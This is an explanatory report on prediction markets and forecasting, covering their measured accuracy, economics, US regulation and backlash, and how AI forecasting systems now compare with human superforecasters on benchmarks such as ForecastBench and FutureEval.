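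Commercial prices also move faster than most forecasts, and a superforecaster team that needs weeks to write a report can't match their speed. In June 2025, when President Trump was considering an attack on Iran's nuclear sites, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, while prediction markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%. American bombers attacked days later. In March 2026, news of escalation in the Iran war pushed Polymarket's odds that US inflation would reach 2.8% to more than 90%, long before most economists would have published new forecasts.

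The best evidence on accuracy comes from a study published in *PNAS* in October 2026. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 resolved forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, spanning ten years and 12 subject areas. The forecasts were made from a few hours to several years ahead. The researchers mainly tested calibration. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the main result that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

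NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life. Accuracy improved after that mostly because forecasters got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, which made later forecasts more useful for decisions.

The researchers did find that the platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Governments and foundations have mostly paid for forecasts on these subjects. If a platform gives an armed clash a 20% chance, the true chance is probably somewhat lower. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed", but the published abstract is more modest.

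The study supports the accuracy of crowd forecasts in general better than it supports the need for commercial ones. Metaculus uses no money and Manifold has mostly used play money, yet the pattern held across the platforms. Several other comparisons also suggest that a huge volume of trading buys little extra accuracy:

- Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, analyses 1,141 markets that his much smaller company ran over 12 years. Their probabilities were off by less than one percentage point on average. This is a company's report on its own product, though it is at least based on a long record.
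- Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University compared 2,500 markets. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Polymarket was the least accurate and Kalshi came next, so PredictIt, with its low limits on each trader, beat both.
- Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright found that Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and other economic figures were unbiased and added information to existing ones, but were not necessarily better, as *Can prediction markets predict?* reports.

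*Asterisk* found that busier markets were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025, then stopped improving at about the time their volume stopped growing.

Polymarket also had two embarrassing elections in late October 2026. Before polls opened in Israel, it gave Gadi Eisenkot a 56% chance of becoming prime minister and Benjamin Netanyahu 27.5%, according to Israelinfo, but the first exit polls put Netanyahu ahead. Bettors had put more than $70 million into the main contract. Three days earlier, Polymarket had favoured Bolsonaro in Brazil, but Lula won. These misses don't contradict the *PNAS* study, since outcomes given a 27.5% chance should happen more than a quarter of the time. They do show why a market price should be treated as no more certain than the probability it states, even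 when bettors have staked that much money.

### Why useful questions stay thin

Fees give an exchange a reason to list whatever people enjoy betting on. At Kalshi's 2025 rates, the exchange earned at most 1.75 cents per contract traded. The median policy market in *Asterisk*'s sample had traded about $30,000 in 2025, which would bring in no more than $525. If the exchange ran Hanson's market maker to improve the price, with the liquidity parameter b set at $1,000, it could lose $693, more than the market's fees. To earn the $24,000 that Good Judgment charged GiveWell for one question, the exchange would need about $1.4 million of trading.

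The useful trading was also concentrated in a few subjects, which the averages don't show. Three subjects accounted for nearly half of the $1.42 billion traded on policy outcomes: a US government shutdown, the nomination of Judy Shelton to chair the Federal Reserve, and a ban on TikTok. US interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast, accounted for 85% of the money in markets that help readers interpret economic news. Speculation about the Epstein files made up two-thirds of the money in markets on whether leaders' claims were true. The best policy markets were probably the 196 on tariffs, because businesses across the economy needed to predict tariffs and had few other forecasts of them.

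Health questions attract little trading on commercial prediction markets unless they are in the news. When Kalshi opened during the COVID-19 pandemic, it offered weekly questions on cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. They attracted about $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, which they did a week later when the Omicron variant arrived. No hospital group or public health agency seems to have adopted the prices. In May 2026, an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship made headlines, and bettors eventually staked about $14 million on whether the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that the probability started at 19% and fell to 5% as the shock wore off. A health agency would have wanted the forecast before the outbreak made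 headlines, when hardly anyone was trading.

Prediction markets can also misprice long-range questions. A trader who is certain that an event will happen within five years can buy the contract at 90 cents and collect $1 at the end, a return of about 2% a year. She could earn more in a savings account, so the price may stay at 90 cents even though informed traders know it is too low. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions, which reduces this problem, but the trader still has to wait five years for a result.

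Conditional questions, such as what unemployment would be if Congress passed a certain bill, are even less attractive. If the bill fails, the exchange must cancel the bets and refund everyone. Metaculus has tried such questions without money at stake, but according to an article in *Asterisk*, decision-makers have not taken them up. The article also found that the useful markets as a whole have not grown since the 2024 election, when they peaked at $534 million a month. The boom in sports betting has therefore not yet brought growth to these markets.

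*Mantic Monday*, a column by a long-standing enthusiast for prediction markets, describes most of the new trading as "degenerate gambling" and gives the example of a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would post in a week. A sponsor who wants better forecasts on a neglected subject still has to pay for them, but could now do so by covering a market maker's losses on chosen questions on an existing exchange. That should cost less than building another SciCast, because the exchange already has software, customers and a licence.

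### The law on event contracts

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows the CFTC to bar an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, an illegal activity or something similar, if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's rule, adopted in 2011, goes further and forbids exchanges to list contracts on the named subjects.

The most disputed word has been "gaming." In 2023 the CFTC blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, on the grounds that they involved gaming. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge ruled that elections were not gaming. Kalshi soon offered contracts on the presidential race and added sports a few months later. The CFTC had meanwhile proposed a stricter rule, but under new leadership it sided with Kalshi.

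*The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (Kalbag, Hinkle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CFTC then withdrew the proposal and told a court that it alone, not the states, had authority over contracts on licensed exchanges. On 25 February 2026, its enforcement staff warned that the usual bans on abusive trading applied to event contracts. On 12 March, it asked for public comments on possible new rules, including rules on insider trading. The same day, its staff reminded exchanges to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate and encouraged them to design sports contracts with the leagues. A week later, Major League Baseball named Polymarket its official prediction market and signed an agreement with the CFTC to protect the integrity of the games.

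The ban on war contracts applies to licensed American exchanges, but Polymarket's international site is outside the CFTC's control and offers them. War contracts are among the markets with the clearest value to people who don't trade on them, so the public gets some of its most useful commercial forecasts from the exchange that US regulators supervise least.

### The backlash of 2025 and 2026

State governments objected first, because they license and tax gambling. In 2025 Nevada and New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts, and Kalshi sued both, arguing that federal law overrides state law. Massachusetts sued Kalshi that September. Utah brought criminal charges, although Gouker reports that by late November 2026 the state had asked to drop them. New York's city council planned a 14 December hearing on a bill to regulate how prediction markets advertise, after its investigators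 found deceptive marketing aimed at young people.

Insider trading raised another concern. Bets on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado surged hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, and Norwegian officials investigated. In January 2026 a Polymarket trader made more than $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power, shortly before US forces captured him. Representative Ritchie Torres then introduced a bill to stop federal officials from betting on government actions they had inside knowledge of.

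Campaign staff were an insider-trading risk before the midterms. Kalshi said it had blocked "dozens" of trades by campaign insiders, but NPR found at least one that got through (Garrett 2026, *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races*).

Insider trading can help people who only read the prices, since it reveals hidden information. But it takes money from other traders, who may leave if they expect to lose to people who already know the answer. In a market on a military operation, it could also warn the target.

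Manipulation is a more direct threat to readers. A campaign's supporters might buy its contracts to make the candidate look like a winner to donors and journalists. Perl (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, describes research finding that a few users held most of the money staked on Israel's election. In one case, two accounts moved a price from 0.7 cents to 6.65 cents. Under Hanson and Oprea's model, better-informed traders should profit by correcting such a move, and in a presidential race they probably would, but prices in a minor race with few traders are easier to distort.

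### Why this industry is harder to stop than a DARPA contract

Critics still object, much as they did in 2003, to people profiting from war and death, and they still worry about manipulation. In 2003 people imagined a terrorist betting on his own attack, though the planned stakes were far too small for that. After the Maduro trade, the more realistic worry was that an American official would bet on a government secret for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Addiction and young customers' losses are mostly new concerns, since the first testers in 2003 would have traded with DARPA's money.

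In 2003 one agency paid for the market, and its director could cancel it in a day. Trading had not begun, so there were no customers to complain. Kalshi's opponents, by contrast, have to win in court state by state, persuade the CFTC to reverse its position, or get a bill through Congress. The company can pay its lawyers out of fees and investment. In December 2025 it and several other firms formed a lobbying group, the Coalition for Prediction Markets. Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, has advised both Kalshi and Polymarket. The Roosevelt Institute's *Prediction Markets Across Sports, Media, and Finance* warns that partnerships in those three industries are entrenching the exchanges, which would make later regulation harder.

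Intrade had customers too, so customers alone are not enough. Kalshi also has a licence and a regulator that argues its case in court.

This protection helps the business more than the forecasts. Politics made up only 4% of Kalshi's trading in Pew's figures, and policy questions were a small part of that. If Congress offered to leave sports contracts alone in return for an end to contracts on elections and government decisions, Kalshi could accept and keep almost all of its revenue.

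## What is left to fund when AI systems forecast as well as the best people?

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast about as accurately as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within a few months, and a single AI forecast could cost less than $10. Making the forecast used to be one of the most expensive parts of the work. Someone still has to choose useful questions, decide how they resolved, and check which forecasters deserve trust. Private buyers have less reason to pay for these tasks.

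### Three ways to compare people with machines

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. Half the questions come from public forecasting sites, including Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND site that has since closed. A program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict.

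In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model tested. By July 2026 several systems had caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time.

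Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100 on the benchmark, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, so both superforecasters and the best AI systems are far from perfect.

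The comparison is less exact than its decimals suggest. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems answered in 2026. FRI adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the company's clients get a team that works together and updates its forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells those teams' work, but the tournament evidence on teamwork and updating supports it. FRI planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

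Metaculus also compares people and bots in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. The British company Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. That September, AI systems took the first two places in the summer contest, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

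Luck matters a great deal in a contest with hundreds of entrants and one season of questions. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen and has reason to promote such results, nevertheless compares them to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

FutureEval is better controlled. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how 173 bots forecast 297 questions in early 2026, while ten of the site's professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of the same ones. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, but the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus used the other 198 questions to pick the ten best bots, so a bot could not join the team through lucky guesses on the questions that counted. On yes-or-no questions, it took the median forecast of each team. If the event happened, the bot team scored

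100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

and if it did not, the formula used each team's probability that it would not. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson gives the average for each season. The last column shows what the score means if the Pros gave the true outcome a 60% chance.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
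| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Winter 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The last two results are statistical ties. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in summer 2026, down from nine in the spring.

A tie on about 100 questions could hide a modest difference. The spring result was compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the Pros to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. Metaculus would need roughly 1,650 shared questions, or 17 seasons at the spring's rate, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points. The contest also covers only events that resolve within about five months. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so the contest no longer compares AI with people working unaided.

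### How an AI forecaster works, and what it costs

An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides its research. Cassi's program first breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. It then collects recent material and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models use the rest to make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

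Metaculus's own test bots are much simpler. Each one searches the news, forecasts the question five times and combines the answers. Its instructions, about 30 lines long, are to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the event might or might not come about. They include giving extra weight to the status quo, which is similar to what the Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers. The best of these bots came 18th in spring 2026, so the more elaborate programs now have an advantage.

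Adding more bots does not always improve a combined forecast. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best. As with people, the result depends on whose forecasts are combined.

The clearest advantage of AI systems is speed. De Neufville estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels.

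In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody can score these answers until 2040, and forecasters who rely on the same evidence can make the same mistake.

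GiveWell paid Good Judgment $24,000 per question, which would buy 3,000 forecasts at FutureSearch's price of $8 each, though Good Judgment's fee also covered a written report. The port needed $720,000 at risk to justify a $24,000 flood forecast, but would need only $240 at risk to justify an $8 one.

Other costs have fallen less. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question. At $40 an hour, that would cost almost $9, slightly more than the forecast itself.

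### Do the machines still need the crowd?

Alexander argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that people can now use AI to get a first-rate forecast on a question that no public site has posted, which used to be difficult. He also thinks ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If he is right, donors seem to have little reason to keep paying for public forecasting platforms.

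But AI systems have been using the forecasts from those platforms. On ForecastBench's market questions, the ones taken from public sites, entrants see the site's current price or crowd forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what someone would score by simply submitting that number, and compared it with the actual scores in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
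|---|---|
| FRI's test models, without the crowd forecast | 51.5 |
| FRI's test models, with it | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the crowd forecast | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than a copier would have. Dominus also tested 527 forecasters against the market price on the day forecasts were due. After allowing for the number of tests, none was clearly better than the market. The test was slightly harsh, because that price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had seen.

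FRI's test models lacked the tools of the best systems, so their score of 51.5 is weak evidence of how Cassi would do without a crowd to consult. Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying. But Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that adds to the evidence that AI systems rely on markets. An AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices.

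Bots tied with the Pros in FutureEval without seeing their forecasts, so the best systems can evidently do a lot without copying. If the public sites closed, AI forecasts would be most at risk on neglected subjects. Kalshi and Polymarket would still supply prices on elections and interest rates, but AI systems might have no crowd forecast to start from on an aid budget or a small country's politics. Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy they would lose.

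### Which questions are still hard?

Officials often want to know what will happen if they do something. In late 2025, FRI tested AI systems on such conditional questions and found that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander interviewed a year later thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. FRI expected better measurements within a few months.

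Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about causes, as the Policy Analysis Market's prices could have done. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if it is weak and a 40% chance if it is strong. The chance of a recession the next year is 70% after a weak start and 20% after a strong one, whoever wins. A perfect forecaster would then give a 53% chance of recession if the opposition wins and about 33% if it loses. A voter might conclude that the opposition causes recessions, although the election result has no effect on them in this example.

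The remedy is to make separate forecasts for a weak and a strong economy. Each would show the same chance of recession whoever won. Ten such background facts produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human panel but would cost an AI user about $8,200 at $8 each. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also fails if the user leaves out a fact that matters.

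FRI is testing AI systems' causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what difference the change makes. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the test could show how much less accurate a system is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

Forecasters also struggle to predict AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one by November. Some experts doubt that forecasters are unusually bad at predicting AI. One unexpectedly fast year can make dozens of forecasts about AI wrong at once, so the misses are not independent evidence.

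Bringing in specialists may not fix this. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the near-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, which had 169 participants. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The weakness matters because, as Alexander notes, people who work on AI safety are among the few who would readily act on forecasts.

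### Who checks the forecasters?

To judge an AI forecaster, a buyer needs its record on hundreds of questions that the seller neither chose nor resolved. Once someone has paid to produce that record, every other buyer can use it for free. Public scoring is therefore still a public good, even though most organisations can now afford to buy their own forecasts.

Forecasting companies also benefit from public contests. South Park Commons, an investor in Preseen, cites the company's results in Metaculus contests as evidence of its skill, and says that other people keep the scores Preseen publishes. Preseen gets credible advertising without running the contests itself.

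Public scoring becomes more valuable if forecasting companies also trade. Alexander met one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, and another who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Such stories overstate the typical result, since people whose bots lost money are less likely to mention it. But if a company's system gives an event a 70% chance while contracts trade at 60 cents, it can expect to make $1,000 by buying 10,000 of them before telling anyone, far more than it would get for selling the forecast. It might sell its best forecasts late, or never. It could even publish a misleading one to move the price. No one has shown that any of these companies has done so.

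A public record would eventually show if a company's forecasts were usually poor, but it might not reveal one slanted forecast among hundreds of good ones. Customers would also need to know whether the company had a financial stake in the outcome.

Harford worries about accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control, because people make predictions partly to influence what happens. For now, the market for forecasting programs looks fairly open. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in FutureEval's spring contest, and no bot in the top ten was clearly better than the rest. But most of the bots depend on the same suppliers. The ten highest-scoring outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used recent OpenAI models. An error in those models could affect many bots' forecasts at once, and averaging the forecasts would not remove it.

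This kind of checking requires open data as well as a leaderboard. Dominus could test ForecastBench's claims because FRI publishes its code and the forecasts. The same analysis showed that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although none of them had changed a forecast. The scale depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, and newer questions had been harder. A company with a private benchmark would have less reason to let outsiders find such quirks.

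Some forecasts also lack a paying customer even at $8, because someone has to think of the question and publish the answer. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows how a small public service could work. Its publisher, Bright Line Watch, is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. It publishes probabilities from experts, Metaculus volunteers and three AI companies side by side, with the AI systems' reasons, so readers can see where they disagree and, later, who was right. This is a modest piece of epistemic infrastructure, the shared tools and institutions that help a society find out and agree on what is true or likely. Researchers still have to select the questions and keep the page up to date, but they no longer need to recruit a crowd for each question.

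### Will cheaper forecasts get used?

De Neufville thinks the harder problem may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts. Like many of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed, he doubts that a probability alone helps much with a decision. He hopes that AI systems can answer a decision-maker's follow-up questions and explore many alternatives, which human panels are often too slow to do. Coefficient Giving wrote in its last call for proposals that a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers.

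Harford suggests that someone who orders a forecast from a machine may miss the discussion that goes into making one, much as a student who gets an AI to write an essay misses the practice of writing it. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI rather than choosing between them.

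How officials respond to low prices will help show why organisations ignored forecasts in the past. If free riding and high costs were the main obstacles, officials are likely to start buying forecasts in large numbers now that a department can afford hundreds from an ordinary office budget. If they still don't, the critics who blamed incentives inside organisations will look right. Donors would then do better to pay for people who help officials frame questions and act on the answers.

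### Who pays for the benchmarks?

Coefficient Giving has provided much of the known funding for the main benchmarks. AI companies whose models Metaculus ranks make some of the donations that cover its contestants' computing costs. They have good reason to continue, since a high place on a respected leaderboard is useful publicity.

The benchmarks share several weaknesses with the older projects. They rely heavily on one foundation, which no longer has a forecasting fund. ForecastBench also takes half its questions from sites it doesn't control. When RAND closed its platform, ForecastBench lost a source of questions that government officials had helped to choose.

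The human comparison is the hardest part to keep up. Programs can write questions from databases and score thousands of AI forecasts every night, but a fair test against people requires recruiting skilled forecasters repeatedly. ForecastBench went two years without doing so, while AI systems improved enormously. If these comparisons stop, the benchmarks can still rank AI systems against each other, but buyers will find it harder to tell when a human panel is worth its price.

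Good Judgment would prefer a test in which people and AI systems forecast continuously, over both short and long periods, on questions nominated by public and private decision-makers. A public dashboard would show the forecasts. This resembles INFER, with AI systems added and a better scoreboard. The company's article ends by inviting others to take up the idea.
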